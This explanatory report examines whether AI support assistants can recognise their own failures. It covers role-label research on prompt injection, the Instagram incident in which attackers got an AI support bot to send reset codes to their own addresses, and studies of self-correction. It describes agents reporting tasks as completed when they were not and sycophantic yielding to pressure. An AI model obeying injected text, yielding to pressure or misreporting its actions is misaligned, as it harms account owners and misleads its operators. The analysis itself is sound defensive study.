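# Whether AI systems in support and security roles can recognise their own failures and respond to reasons

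## What would it mean for a support assistant to recognise its own failure?

A support assistant is a language model that deals with a company's customers or staff and may also act on their accounts. Language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are programs that take in a text and produce a continuation of it. When a chatbot only answers questions, a wrong answer has no effect until somebody acts on it. But companies now also let assistants reset passwords, issue refunds and sort reports of security flaws. An error in those jobs takes effect at once, for example by sending money out of the company or letting a stranger into somebody's account. It therefore matters whether the assistant can catch its own errors and whether it changes course when given a good reason.

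However, "recognising a failure" can mean several things, and the assistant is only one part of a larger system. An ordinary request shows the parts.

### A password reset, step by step

Suppose a customer of an online shop cannot log in. She writes in the support chat that she has lost her password and asks for a reset.

Before the model reads her message, it reads instructions that the operator, here the shop, has written in advance. They cover how to greet people, what the refund rules are, and when to pass a case to a person or to a stricter procedure (escalation). They also list the tools the model may use, including one that sends a password reset link and needs an account and an email address. The customer sees none of this, since end users see only the finished conversation, as *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) points out.

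The model cannot send a link by itself. It produces only text, and a tool call is text in an agreed form that requests an action from other software. OpenAI (2025) describes the procedure in a guide to its openly released gpt-oss models. The model writes the name of the tool and the details the tool needs, followed by a marker that requests the call. The software around the model stops it at that marker, runs the tool, adds the output to the conversation as a new message and starts the model again on the whole text. In the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) call this software the "harness". They describe an agent, which works in steps and reads the results of its actions, as a language model plus the harness. To reset a password, an agent might need several rounds to look up the account, send the link, read the result and tell the customer.

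After the tool call and before the link is sent, ordinary software should check whether the requester is entitled to the action. This is called an authorisation check. For a reset, the software might compare the address in the tool call with the one on file and refuse if they differ, regardless of what anyone types into the chat.

An operator could instead put the same rule in the instructions, telling the model to send links only to the address on file, but this is weaker. OpenAI's guide makes this point about a much smaller matter, the format of an answer. Instructions influence the format but don't guarantee it, so a developer who needs a guarantee has to enforce it in software. Satya Nadella (2026), who runs Microsoft, takes the same view of the whole system in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*. He wants companies to treat models like employees with access to sensitive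 systems by establishing their identity, limiting their privileges and logging their activity. This is an executive's opinion, not a finding, but the argument doesn't depend on the model being malicious, because any capable actor with access can make mistakes or come under someone else's influence.

The tool then returns a confirmation, an error code or a refusal. Meanwhile, the operator's software should log each tool call, its details and its outcome. A complete log preserves the trajectory, the full record of the agent's steps on the task. The operator can also check the assistant's own account against it. If the assistant has told the customer that a link is on its way but the log contains a refused call, the operator knows to believe the log.

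### Role labels

The model receives the operator's instructions, the customer's messages, tool output and its own earlier replies as one long text, with role labels marking where each piece came from. The gpt-oss format has five labels: "system" for basic settings, "developer" for the operator's instructions, "user" for the customer's messages, "assistant" for the model's own output and "tool" for tool output.

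The labels also determine which instructions take priority when they conflict. The gpt-oss models should follow the system message first, then the developer's, then the user's, and so on down to tool output. Suppose the account record includes an old delivery note containing the sentence "send everything to my new address". The model should treat that as information about a parcel, not as an order to redirect a reset link. OpenAI's current rules for its models are based on a similar ranking. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both.

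Models learn in training to respect this ranking, but only imperfectly. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how far a model's internal processing follows the labels. Their set of roles differs slightly from the gpt-oss list: system, user, tool, the model's written reasoning and its replies to the user. They wrapped identical passages of web text in each role's label and trained a simple classifier to tell, from the model's internal activity alone, which label a passage had. Because the passages were the same, the classifier could learn only the differences that the labels made to that activity.

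The researchers then applied the classifier to a short conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b. With the correct labels in place, it gave the model's written reasoning an average probability of 85% of being the model's own reasoning. The figure was 83% with all labels removed and 85% with the entire conversation under the "user" label. The result depended on the style of the passage, and the label made almost no difference. Similarly, in three models, text written in the style of a user but placed under the "tool" label registered as user text with a probability of between 79 and 88%.

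The method requires access to a model's internals, so outsiders cannot use it on commercial models that run only on a company's servers. For models it can be used on, an operator should not assume that a label will stop a delivery note from affecting the model as a request would.

Even if an assistant respects the "user" label perfectly, the label means only that the text came from the customer's side of the chat, not that the customer typed it. This limit matters more in customer support than elsewhere. A thief can type exactly the same request as the locked-out customer, and attackers have taken over Instagram accounts through that company's AI support assistant.

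### Four abilities

People who ask whether an assistant "knows when it has gone wrong" may mean any of four abilities: noticing an error, noticing deception, revising for good reasons, and reporting truthfully what happened. The password reset shows how an assistant can have one of these abilities without another.

Suppose the shop has two accounts under the customer's name, and the assistant requests a reset for the wrong one. The tool's output includes an account number that does not match the one she gave. The text the model reads now contains evidence of the error, and an assistant that could notice errors would stop, cancel the link and start again with the right account.

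Now suppose that the account is right and the link goes where the requester asked, but the requester is a thief. Every step matches the request, so an assistant that is excellent at catching its own slips finds none. Its error is a false belief about who is asking. Any evidence against that belief lies in the conversation or outside it, such as an address that nobody has used before or a story that does not fit the order history. Conversely, an assistant might flag every suspicious newcomer and still mix up two account numbers.

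Revising for good reasons matters when somebody objects. The real customer writes that the link went to the wrong account and quotes an order number, which the assistant can look up. Another person writes angrily, for the third time, that the assistant is useless and must send the link to a new address. A good assistant revises in response to the order number, which is a reason, but does not give in to the anger, which is only pressure. Sycophancy is giving way to a user's view because the user holds it, not because it is right. A sycophantic assistant will look open to correction as long as the people correcting it are right, so a trial with only honest customers would never expose the fault.

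The assistant can also fail in what it tells people afterwards. It might fix the mix-up between the two accounts without mentioning that a reset link for the other one went out. It might also tell the customer that her link is on its way after the authorisation check has refused the request. Van Duijn and colleagues discuss similar behaviour in agents studied by Shapira and colleagues in 2026, which reported tasks as completed when the state of the system showed otherwise. The textbook treats these cases as failures of self-monitoring, since nothing had compared the agents' statements with the facts. People make many such checks out of habit, but somebody has to build them into agents.

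Truthful reporting is at least an official aim at OpenAI. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, presents the company's revised description of how its models should behave and includes honesty and transparency among its five core values. Newsroom America summarises this as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. For an assistant with tools, the most relevant part is being truthful about what it does.

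An apology is a poor substitute for such a report. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz argue in *Chatbot apologies* that chatbots produce text in the form of an apology because they echo the kinds of things people say. If a customer complains about a link that in fact went to the right place, the assistant may well apologise anyway, and the apology then contains no information about what happened.

OpenAI's guide tells developers to drop the model's earlier written reasoning from the conversation once it has given its final answer, which makes honest reporting harder still. If the customer later asks why the assistant chose that account, a gpt-oss model set up this way has access to its earlier replies but not to the reasoning that led to them. It has to reconstruct a reason, and the reconstruction can be wrong without any intent to mislead.

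### Monitoring and control

Psychologists faced a similar problem when they studied how people judge their own memory, and one distinction they drew applies well here. In *Metamemory*, Nelson and Narens (1990) divide mental processes into two levels. The object level does the work, such as learning a list of words, and the meta level contains a model of that work. Monitoring carries information about the state of the object level up to the meta level. Control runs the other way, and starts, continues or ends an action at the object level. Nelson and Narens compare the two to a telephone handset, with monitoring as listening and control as speaking.

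A system can have either monitoring or control without the other. Control yields no information about the object level, so a system that acts on itself without monitoring has no information about the state it is changing. An example would be a harness that sends every reset link twice in case the first got lost. Nelson and Narens also describe a "spylike" mechanism, which has information about a system but no power over it. In support, this would be an assistant that writes in its reasoning that the address does not match the one on file, then sends the link anyway.

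It can be hard to tell from the outside whether monitoring or control has failed. In one of Nelson's experiments, people studied items at their own pace and were told to continue until they were sure they could recall every one, but they then recalled only 49%. Perhaps they misjudged their memory, or perhaps they had doubts and stopped anyway; Nelson and Narens call for more research on the role of motivation. A misdirected reset link is ambiguous in the same way, and the right fix depends on which explanation is correct. If the assistant never detected the mismatch, the operator can make the tool's output clearer, for example by showing the address on file next to the one requested. If the assistant detected it and went ahead, clearer output will not help much, and the operator needs software that turns the warning into a halt or an escalation. Van Duijn and colleagues judge the evidence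 for control in language models to be weaker than the evidence for monitoring, with signals of trouble often present but unused.

Noticing an error, noticing deception and stating well-founded confidence are all forms of monitoring, and confidence has its own measures. Revising for good reasons requires control as well as monitoring. Reporting is a further step, since a system can detect and correct a problem without telling anyone. Nelson and Narens are cautious about reports even from humans. They treat a person's account of their own mind as a reading from an imperfect instrument, to be compared with performance, rather than as direct access to the mind.

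It also matters which part of the system detects the failure. When the authorisation check blocks a reset link to a strange address, the system as a whole has detected the problem and protected the customer's account, but the assistant hasn't detected anything. Operators may reasonably care only that the account is safe, but they should not credit the assistant for catching the problem, because it will behave no better the next time it has a tool without such a check.

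### The dispute over words

Some philosophers object to describing any of this in mental terms. In *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, Pantsar and Fabry (2024) reject three popular words for chatbots' false statements. "Hallucinating" means having a perceptual experience without a stimulus, but there is no evidence that chatbots have perceptual experiences, and producing text is more like acting than perceiving. "Confabulating" about one's past means seeming to remember events that never happened to one, and a chatbot has no personal past to misremember. "Bullshit", which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt defines as speech indifferent to truth, implies a speaker with an agenda. Pantsar and Fabry prefer plain descriptions such as "factually incorrect", "inaccurate" or "wrong". They also ask what anyone gains by talking about a chatbot as if it were an intentional agent.

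The worry about saying that a machine "wants" or "understands" something is partly practical. Hardly anybody thinks a thermostat really wants the room to be warm, but it is easy to take such language literally when it describes a fluent chatbot, and users may then expect understanding where there is none. This is likely to happen in customer support because assistants apologise so readily.

Others use such words for whatever behaviour they can measure. van Duijn and colleagues distinguish using a phrase like "the agent decides" for practical purposes from making claims about the agent's mental states. They cite the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", the practice of ascribing beliefs and desires to a system whenever doing so predicts its behaviour well. Nelson and Narens take a similar approach to human self-reports, so using the words in this measurable sense does not hold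 machines to a looser standard than people.

Pantsar and Fabry's case is strongest against words that imply a whole mechanism, as "hallucinate" implies perception. They do not object to "mistake", which is in their own title. Their preferred adjectives suit single statements but are not enough to describe a system that acts in steps. Two assistants may both send a reset link for the wrong account, and "wrong" describes both equally well. If one then cancels the link and the other ends the chat without doing so, we need a verb to describe the difference.

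From here on, "recognise", "notice" and "mistake" therefore have the measurable sense and imply nothing about an inner life. A mistake is an answer or action that is wrong by a standard somebody else can check, such as the address on file. An assistant recognises a mistake if the mistake changes what it says or does next in a way that fits the mistake. Researchers can test for this by giving an assistant two conversations that differ only in the error and comparing what it does next. If it apologises equally in both, the apology is not evidence of recognition.

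## How did Instagram's AI support assistant let attackers take over accounts?

On 31 May 2026 Meta, which owns Instagram, discovered that attackers were using an AI support tool to reset other people's Instagram passwords. Much as in the shop's password reset, someone gave an email address that was not on file, and the system sent the means to reset the password to that address. Meta's notices to state attorneys general and the first press reports agree on most of the sequence but differ on the cause. The cause matters because a more careful assistant might have prevented the thefts if the assistant was deceived, but might have made little difference if other software failed.

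### Launch, takeovers and repair

Meta previewed the assistant in December 2025 and began rolling it out widely on 19 March 2026, according to an update to Meta's *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025). In its launch post, Meta (2026) promised that the assistant would resolve account problems "from start to finish" and typically reply in under five seconds. It could already carry out some actions on Facebook, including password resets, and Meta planned to extend this to Instagram later. Meta had also begun offering the assistant to people who were locked out of Facebook or Instagram, at first in selected cases in the US and Canada. This use is riskier because these people cannot show who they are by logging in.

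The attacks took little skill. The first press report, 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, describes a video in which an attacker names the target account and writes, "Just link my new email address." According to the security news site Krebs on Security (2026), the attacker in the video had disguised their location to appear near the owner's home. The assistant sent a one-time code to the new address, which the attacker could use to reset the password. MacRumors' *Meta AI Support Bot Helped Hackers Hijack Instagram Accounts* (2026) reports that in some cases the system also asked for a selfie, and attackers used AI to get past that check.

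The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 17 April as the start of the breach and 20,225 people as affected, an average of about 450 a day until the discovery on 31 May. The pace was probably uneven, since takeovers increased once instructions spread on the messaging app Telegram. The breach may have started before 17 April, because Telegram users had been discussing the flaw since March, according to 404 Media's reporting as cited in Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026).

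The national total of 20,225 is presumably an upper bound, although This Week in Security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* gives it as "at least 20,225". Meta described its count for Nebraska as an upper bound in *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter of 5 June to the state's attorney general. The company reported 37 affected users there, counting people whose password someone had reset through the tool, who had no two-factor authentication, and whose account an unauthorised party had probably entered. It said that some of them may have been recovering their own accounts.

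However, 20,225 is an upper bound on stolen accounts, not on wrongly sent resets. Meta left out accounts with two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof at login, such as a code sent to the owner's phone. Attackers could trigger resets for those accounts too, but could not get in. The system may therefore have sent resets to the wrong person more often than the total suggests.

There is fairly good evidence that two-factor authentication blocked the attack, although MacRumors reported that attackers appeared to have bypassed it in some cases. Engadget amended its story on 10 June to clarify that attackers had not compromised any accounts protected by it. Meta said the same in its letter, and so did the hackers who released the video, who had no obvious reason to play down their method. Krebs on Security noted that even a code sent by text message, the weakest form Instagram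 offers, would probably have stopped the attackers.

Meta wrote that it disabled the tool on the day it discovered the attacks and cancelled every reset link sent through the faulty route. It then required a security check on all potentially affected accounts and told their owners to choose new passwords. Before restoring the tool, it planned to fix how the system compares the address a requester gives with the one on the account. It was also reviewing similar recovery procedures across its other services.

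On 1 June, Meta spokesman Andy Stone announced that the company had resolved the problem. But the next day more users reported losing their accounts, and members of the Telegram channels claimed that the method still worked, according to TechCrunch reporting cited in The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta's AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* (2026). Some of those users may have lost their accounts in other ways. Meta confirms that somebody hacked the Obama White House's dormant account, the most famous one in the story, but disputes that the attackers used this method.

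### Was the assistant tricked?

Most early reports said that attackers had deceived the chatbot. Krebs on Security described instructions for tricking it, and Reuters' *High-profile Meta AI chatbot breach spotlights security risks of automation* (2026) said attackers had "persuaded" it. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at the security group Black Lotus Labs, compared the case to social engineering, which means getting access or information by deceiving whoever guards it. He told Krebs on Security that AI bots are as eager to help as human support staff, and as vulnerable to trickery.

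Meta gave Nebraska's attorney general a different explanation. It said the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended", but a bug in "a separate code path" kept the system from properly checking the address. When someone supplied an address that had never belonged to the account, the system sent a reset link instead of rejecting the request.

Reuters also cited experts who classed the attack as prompt injection, in which an attacker places text in what a model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. The label fits this attack poorly, because the attackers made their request openly, as users, and asked for the kind of help the assistant was there to give. It would suit the delivery note in the shop's account record. Meta's product page lists regaining access to an account and changing contact information among the assistant's functions, on Facebook first and on Instagram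 soon. Willison (2026), the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", thought this case hardly qualified and blamed Meta for connecting a support bot to a process in which a single request could take over an account. Brian Westnedge of the security firm Red Sift similarly told Reuters that the model had "privileged actions without privileged access controls".

The attackers did lie, since they claimed accounts that were not theirs, so "tricked" is accurate in that sense. The word describes how the attack looked from the chat window, but it doesn't explain why such a crude lie worked so often. A missing comparison does, because the system would then fail in the same way for everybody, however they phrased the request. It would also explain an unconfirmed claim by some developers, reported by Android Authority, that Meta at first removed only the button that opened the support chat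 and left the software behind it exposed. Removing the button would not have fixed a fault in that software.

The repairs listed in Meta's letter are also consistent with its explanation, since none of them involves retraining the model or giving it new instructions. But this is weak support, because Meta wrote both the explanation and the list, and a company facing regulators has reason to describe a failure as a bug rather than a reckless design.

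Whether the assistant "functioned as intended" also depends on what Meta intended it to do. If it was only supposed to collect an address and pass it to other software, which decided whether to accept it, then the assistant did its job and the other software failed. If Meta expected the assistant to verify who was asking, then the assistant failed. The letter does not say which job the assistant had.

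Meta and the press also describe slightly different events. Meta says the system sent a reset link to an address unconnected with the account. 404 Media and Krebs on Security, drawing on the attackers' video, report that the attackers first asked the assistant to link the new address to the account, and the reset followed. The difference could matter a great deal for the fix. If the system saves the attacker's address to the account before the reset, comparing that address with the one on file will produce a match and let the attacker through. In that case, a check on resets won't protect accounts unless the system also checks changes of address.

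The notices and press reports do not include the instructions Meta gave the assistant, the list of tools it could use, or the conversation logs with the tool output. Without these, nobody outside Meta can tell whether the assistant saw the address on file, was instructed to ask for proof, or ever turned anyone away.

### What was there to recognise?

If the assistant saw only the chat and the software's confirmation that the code or link had been sent, nothing it read would have indicated an error. Even the confirmation would have been true, since the message did go to the address the requester had given.

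The account's real owner could have typed the same words as the attacker, so the assistant could not tell them apart from the request alone. If one such request in a hundred comes from an attacker, an assistant that grants them all gives away one account in every hundred, and an assistant that refuses them all leaves 99 owners locked out. Better self-monitoring would not improve either result, because the assistant needs evidence that differs between owner and attacker, such as a code sent to the phone number already on the account.

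The system apparently used some evidence of this kind. MacRumors and Engadget both inferred from the attackers' method that Meta relied on location, and both quoted Meta's earlier claim that its systems "recognize the device you usually use and familiar locations better than ever". But the attackers had faked their location, so if the assistant received that signal at all, it made them look more like the account's owner.

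If the assistant could also see the address on file, it could see that the requested address was different. That is normal in account recovery, because people often ask to use a new address when they can no longer open the old one. The mismatch would have been a reason to ask for proof, but weak evidence of theft on its own.

Even without detecting a lie, an assistant could have noticed that the requester hadn't proved their identity. A careful clerk who is unsure whether a colleague has checked a customer's identity will ask before handing over the keys. Whether the assistant should have asked depends on what Meta had told it. Going ahead was reasonable if Meta had told it that the recovery software verified every requester, but it was a failure of judgement if Meta had told it to verify people itself and it skipped that step.

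Even then, the missing authorisation check was the more important fault. A working check would have blocked the thief's address even if the assistant had accepted it. Without one, a stricter assistant would have stopped some thieves at the first attempt, but they could have reworded the request and tried again. If the developers cited by Android Authority were right, attackers could also have bypassed the chat altogether.

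The attack was probably easier to detect across conversations than within any one of them, because a single reset to a new address is unremarkable, but thousands in a few weeks might not be. Meta had software that looked for similar patterns. Its launch post described an AI system that had prevented a takeover after detecting a login from a new location, a changed password and edits to the profile, each of which a human reviewer might have found harmless alone. The Instagram attackers had removed the first of those signals by faking their location. Meta did not mention in its letter whether any such system was monitoring the accounts, and the takeovers continued for more than six weeks before the company discovered them.

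### Victims who could not reach a person

People who had lost their accounts told 404 Media that they had no way to escalate the problem to a human. Some also tried to recover their accounts through the assistant and failed, according to MacRumors. The attack itself may partly explain this, because once a thief's address is on the account, the real owner's details no longer match the record.

Jane Wong, a security researcher who used to work at Meta, however, told Reuters that it took about five to ten minutes to reinstate her account. Nobody has published figures on how long other victims waited.

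Users complained that they couldn't get help from Meta long before the assistant existed. In a 2024 letter to Meta from state attorneys general (National Association of Attorneys General, 2024), a business owner describes trying every channel and never getting a response. In Michigan, complaints about lockouts from social media accounts rose from 50 in 2022 to 185 in 2023, according to the Michigan Department of Attorney General's *AG Nessel Joins Bipartisan Coalition Calling on Meta to Protect User Accounts* (2024). Engadget's *Meta says it's fixing its broken support system* reports that some users found suing Meta in small claims court a more reliable way to get help. In December 2025, Meta conceded that its support "hasn't always met expectations" and presented AI as part of the solution.

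So the assistant did not create the shortage of human help, but without escalation to a person, a victim of its error has to appeal to the system that made the error. In the launch post, Meta promised that people would keep a key role in the "highest risk and most critical decisions". Its examples were appeals against disabled accounts and reports to law enforcement. They did not include giving a stranger access to an account.

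### Would a human help desk have done better?

It is far from certain that a human agent would have verified the requester's identity, although The Next Web asserted this. In July 2025 Clorox, an American maker of cleaning products, sued its IT help desk contractor, Cognizant, over a cyberattack in August 2023. In one call transcript included in the suit and reported by Reuters (2025), the caller says he has no password and so cannot connect, and the help desk worker offers to provide one.

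The Record's *Clorox lawsuit says help-desk contractors handed over passwords in 2023 cyberattack* gives more detail on the allegations. Clorox had told the desk never to reset credentials without verifying the caller. From January 2023, workers were to use a verification tool or, if it was unavailable, ask for the caller's username and manager's name. On 11 August, Clorox alleges, a worker skipped these checks and reset two passwords for someone posing as an employee. The caller also got the desk to reset the employee's second login factor more than once and change the phone number that received the codes. The attacker then used the same approach to get into an IT security employee's account, which gave them privileged access to the network. Clorox puts its losses at $380 million.

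Cognizant denies responsibility, saying that Clorox hired it for a narrow set of help desk services, which it reasonably performed, and that it did not manage Clorox's cybersecurity. The court has not decided who is right. In March 2026 a judge dismissed a claim of intentional misrepresentation but let most of the suit go ahead (Atkins, 2026, *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing*).

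If Clorox's allegations are true, its procedure failed because a worker could complete a reset without following it. Meta's software also completed resets without proof of ownership. A human clerk's common sense and ability to hear a caller's voice do not replace software that withholds the reset until the caller has passed a check. Cognizant and Meta both maintain that their support service did what it was meant to do and that the security failure lay elsewhere.

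Instagram's reset left the second login factor in place, which stopped the attackers. At Clorox, the help desk allegedly reset that factor on request, removing the protection. Attackers can get around two-factor authentication if the procedure for people who say they have lost their second factor is weak.

The cases differ most in scale. Clorox describes several calls about two employees, each of which occupied a worker. Someone who phones a human help desk repeatedly may also reach different people, one of whom may refuse or raise the alarm. Meta's assistant was available around the clock, could talk to many people at once and ran the same faulty software in every conversation. A method that worked for one attacker was therefore likely to work for the next, which is why a video on Telegram was so useful. The number of accounts doesn't reliably indicate the damage, however, since two employees'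 accounts were allegedly enough to halt manufacturing at Clorox.

Uniformity also helps the defender, because a single correction to the software could protect every later conversation. Meta says it shut down the tool and cancelled the outstanding links within a day. A company with a human help desk has to change each worker's habits. Clorox says that its service desk manager met Cognizant's team managers every week to go over rules and updates, and that the worker on the phone ignored the procedure anyway.

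## Can a language model find the errors in its own answers?

Meta's assistant may never have read anything that showed it was dealing with thieves. Other errors are much easier to catch, because the conversation already contains all the evidence. Suppose a customer returns five $16 shirts, and an AI assistant writes "5 × 16 = 96" in its working and promises her $96. Nobody has deceived it, and it could find the correct refund, $80, by redoing the multiplication.

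*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) defines three separate tasks involved in correcting an error like this. Detection means judging that a solution contains an error, location means pointing to the first wrong step, and repair means producing a solution with the right answer. An assistant might detect that $96 is too much but wrongly locate the error in the number of shirts. It might also repair the error without detecting it, by redoing the sum and getting $80 without ever mentioning the $96. The customer then gets the right refund, but if the assistant had already quoted her $96, she gets no explanation of why the figure changed.

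A model can miss an error, or detect it and fail to repair it. Luo, Wei and colleagues found in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) that ten agents that could run tests on their own work detected 61% of their wrong solutions and repaired 49% of the ones they detected. Finding and fixing errors is harder for an assistant that has only its own text to check.

### Asking a model to check again

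The obvious remedy is to ask the model to check its answer. Huang, Chen and colleagues did much to damage this method's good reputation in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023). They asked a model a question, told it to review its answer for problems, and then asked the question again with the review included. They gave the model no hint about whether its answer was right. This restriction matters because, as *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) explains, an improvement guided by a search result, a program's output or a person doesn't show that the model can find its own mistakes.

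Accuracy fell when GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 reviewed their own answers. On school maths problems, GPT-4 went from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5 lost only about a percentage point on those problems, but on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge it dropped from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round. Many of the wrong options in that test looked plausible, and asking the model to find problems may have pushed it towards another option.

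Earlier studies had reported gains because they used the answer key to decide when the model should stop revising. When Huang and colleagues did the same, GPT-3.5's score on the maths problems rose from 75.9% to 84.3%. Using the key prevented the model from revising any right answer, but a support assistant has no answer key. The wording of the request also mattered. When the researchers simply asked GPT-4 Turbo to verify its answer and explain, it scored 91.0% on the maths problems, compared with 91.5% without any review.

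These models are long out of date, and self-review no longer always makes a model's answers worse. In *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model* (2026), the small open model Qwen3-8B answered 783 of 1,000 maths questions correctly at first and 788 after reviewing its own answers. It rarely abandoned a right answer, but a net gain of five is tiny compared with the 217 it first got wrong.

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, looked for the stage at which self-correction fails. Models struggled to find mistakes even in clear-cut cases, but did better on all five kinds of reasoning task once the researchers told them where the mistake was. Finding errors therefore seemed harder than repairing them. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports the same difficulty with students' maths solutions, even when the model can see a correct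 solution. A model may miss an error because it doesn't know enough to recognise it, or because it doesn't apply what it knows to its own text.

### The self-correction blind spot

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025, since revised) separates these reasons by putting the same error in two places. In one version, the user asks what 1 + 1 is and adds that the answer is 3. In the other, the user only asks the question, and the researcher writes "The answer is 3" into the model's turn, as if the model had said it, then lets the model continue. If a model corrects the user's error but not the same error in its own turn, it can evidently do the sum.

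Tsui calls the gap between the two versions the self-correction blind spot and calculates it as

blind spot = 1 − (success rate with the error in the model's turn ÷ success rate with the error in the user's message).

On school maths problems, Llama-3.1-8B reached the right final answer 65.2% of the time when the error was in the user's message, but only 1.9% of the time when it was in the model's own answer. This is a blind spot of 97%, meaning the relative drop in the success rate rather than the share of errors missed. Across 14 open models without reasoning training, the blind spot averaged 64.5%, a loss of nearly two thirds of the success rate.

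Tsui also added the word "Wait" after the model's wrong answer before letting it continue. The table gives the average share of correct final answers across the 14 models.

| Questions | Error in the user's message | Error in the model's turn | Error in the model's turn, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 286 trivial questions | 91% | 50% | 96% |
| 1,313 school maths problems | 88% | 18% | 80% |
| 448 harder maths problems | 62% | 20% | 50% |

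Adding the word "Wait" reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. The word contains no information about the error, so the models must already have been able to correct many of these mistakes. "But" and "However" also helped, though less on the maths problems.

These results don't justify adding "Wait" after every answer. Every item in the benchmark contains an error, so they don't measure how often the word would make a model abandon a right answer, as happened in the experiments by Huang and colleagues. Many commercial models also don't let customers write into the model's turn. Tsui measured blind spots of 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, two models that allowed this.

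The two versions differ in where the error appears in the conversation as well as in whose error it is. When a user writes "the answer is 3", the model is expected to reply, but when the model has just written "The answer is 3" itself, it has finished the task and may stop. Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot separate the effect of a text's label from the effect of its position.

### The role-label experiment

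Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) dealt with part of this problem in *The Self-Correction Illusion* by telling the model in every condition to check its work. They tested nine models on arithmetic and two kinds of logic puzzle, with 30 cases for each of 12 combinations of model and task.

In one example, the model solves a word problem that requires multiplying 5 by 16, writing its reasoning in marked blocks. The researchers then insert a new block containing the false claim "5 × 16 = 96" and let the model continue for two turns. They discard the case if the model corrects the claim. Otherwise, they tell it to audit its reasoning, name any wrong intermediate result and correct it before giving a final answer.

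They run this last step in five conditions. In the baseline, the claim appears only in the model's own reasoning. In the other four, the researchers add a second copy under an outside label:

- a user's message that begins with "Wait,"
- a user's message containing only the claim
- the output of a calculator tool
- a system message that presents the claim as a memory.

Software confirms that every copy matches the original character for character, and the instruction to audit stays the same.

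Another language model then judges whether the reply explicitly identifies the claim as wrong. A reply such as "the memory says 96; that is incorrect, because 5 × 16 is 80" counts as a success. If the reply recalculates and answers 80 without mentioning the 96, it counts as a failure, although a customer would get the right refund.

By this measure, outside labels made a large difference. The best label raised the rate of explicit rejection by 23 to 93 percentage points in the 10 settings with a statistically significant gain. Nine of those gains remained significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. In the two settings without a significant gain, the models rejected the claim in 67% and 77% of baseline cases, which left less room for improvement.

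The researchers also counted right final answers for two models on arithmetic. All figures in the table are out of 30 cases.

| Where the claim appears | Qwen2.5-72B: rejects claim | Qwen2.5-72B: right answer | Llama-3.3-70B: rejects claim | Llama-3.3-70B: right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own reasoning only | 5 | 23 | 0 | 21 |
| User's message with "Wait," | 12 | 24 | 17 | 22 |
| User's message | 13 | 26 | 18 | 24 |
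| Calculator output | 13 | 23 | 1 | 26 |
| Memory | 21 | 24 | 26 | 17 |

In the baseline, Llama never rejected the false claim, yet it answered 21 of 30 problems correctly. When the claim was presented as a memory, Llama rejected it in 26 cases but answered only 17 problems correctly. There is no sign that rejecting the claim improved the answers. The drop could be due to chance, since none of the changes in final answers was statistically significant for either model.

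So the experiment mainly tests whether a model reports an error, and much less whether it escapes the consequences. Both matter in support. The customer mainly needs the right refund, while the operator also needs to know that the assistant wrote a wrong figure, since that figure may already have gone into a message or a record. The rates do not show how often either happens in practice, because the researchers kept only cases where the model at first left the claim uncorrected.

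### Missing ability, training data or labels?

Lack of ability cannot explain most of the blind spot for planted errors, since the same models corrected the same errors elsewhere. It may explain more of the failure to correct errors that models make themselves. A model that writes "5 × 16 = 96" on its own may be worse at multiplication than one whose text had the error inserted by a researcher. Tsui collected errors that three small models had made and left uncorrected, mostly in maths, and showed them to the same models as if the user had made them. The models then caught only 4.3 to 10.8% of the errors, depending on the model and the test.

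That figure is a lower bound on how many errors the models knew enough to catch, because a model can also overlook a user's error that it knows enough to correct. Moving the text to a different place in the conversation helped the models catch at most about one real error in nine, so a lack of ability could explain much of the rest. Larger models might do better, but the test with real errors did not include them.

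Training data probably explains why models fail to use the ability they have. Tsui counted words that signal a correction, such as "Wait" and "However", in collections of examples that developers use to train models. In five ordinary collections, at least half the examples contained none of these words, and 95% contained at most one. In two large collections written by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, the typical example contained 30 of these words in one collection and 170 in the other. People who write example answers usually submit only the corrected final version, so their answers rarely include a mistake followed by its correction.

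To test this explanation, Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from one of the reasoning collections, and the blind spot shrank by 76.0%. Over 98% of the examples were unrelated to maths, yet the model improved on maths problems, which suggests that it had learned a general habit of rechecking. The 76.0% figure slightly overstates the improvement, because the gap also narrowed when the model got worse at handling the user's errors. On school maths, its success with its own errors rose from 2% to 36%, while its success with the user's errors fell from 65% to 56%.

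The evidence that labels matter is strong, but in the experiment by Chen and colleagues, each outside label came with a second copy of the claim, and the repetition alone might have drawn the model's attention. To test this, they repeated the claim inside Qwen2.5-72B's own reasoning. The model rejected it in 7 of 30 cases, compared with 5 without the repetition and 21 when the copy appeared as a memory, so repetition was clearly not the main cause of the increase.

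But the system label by itself did little. When the researchers kept the system message but replaced the word "memory" with the nonsense tag "xqzy", the model rejected the claim in only 9 cases. It rejected the claim in 10 cases when they put it in plain brackets with no new role. A label seems to help when it makes the claim look like a statement from a recognisable source, which the model can then name and dispute. Chen and colleagues call this addressability. This explanation also fits the poor result for Llama with calculator output, although nobody has established why that label failed.

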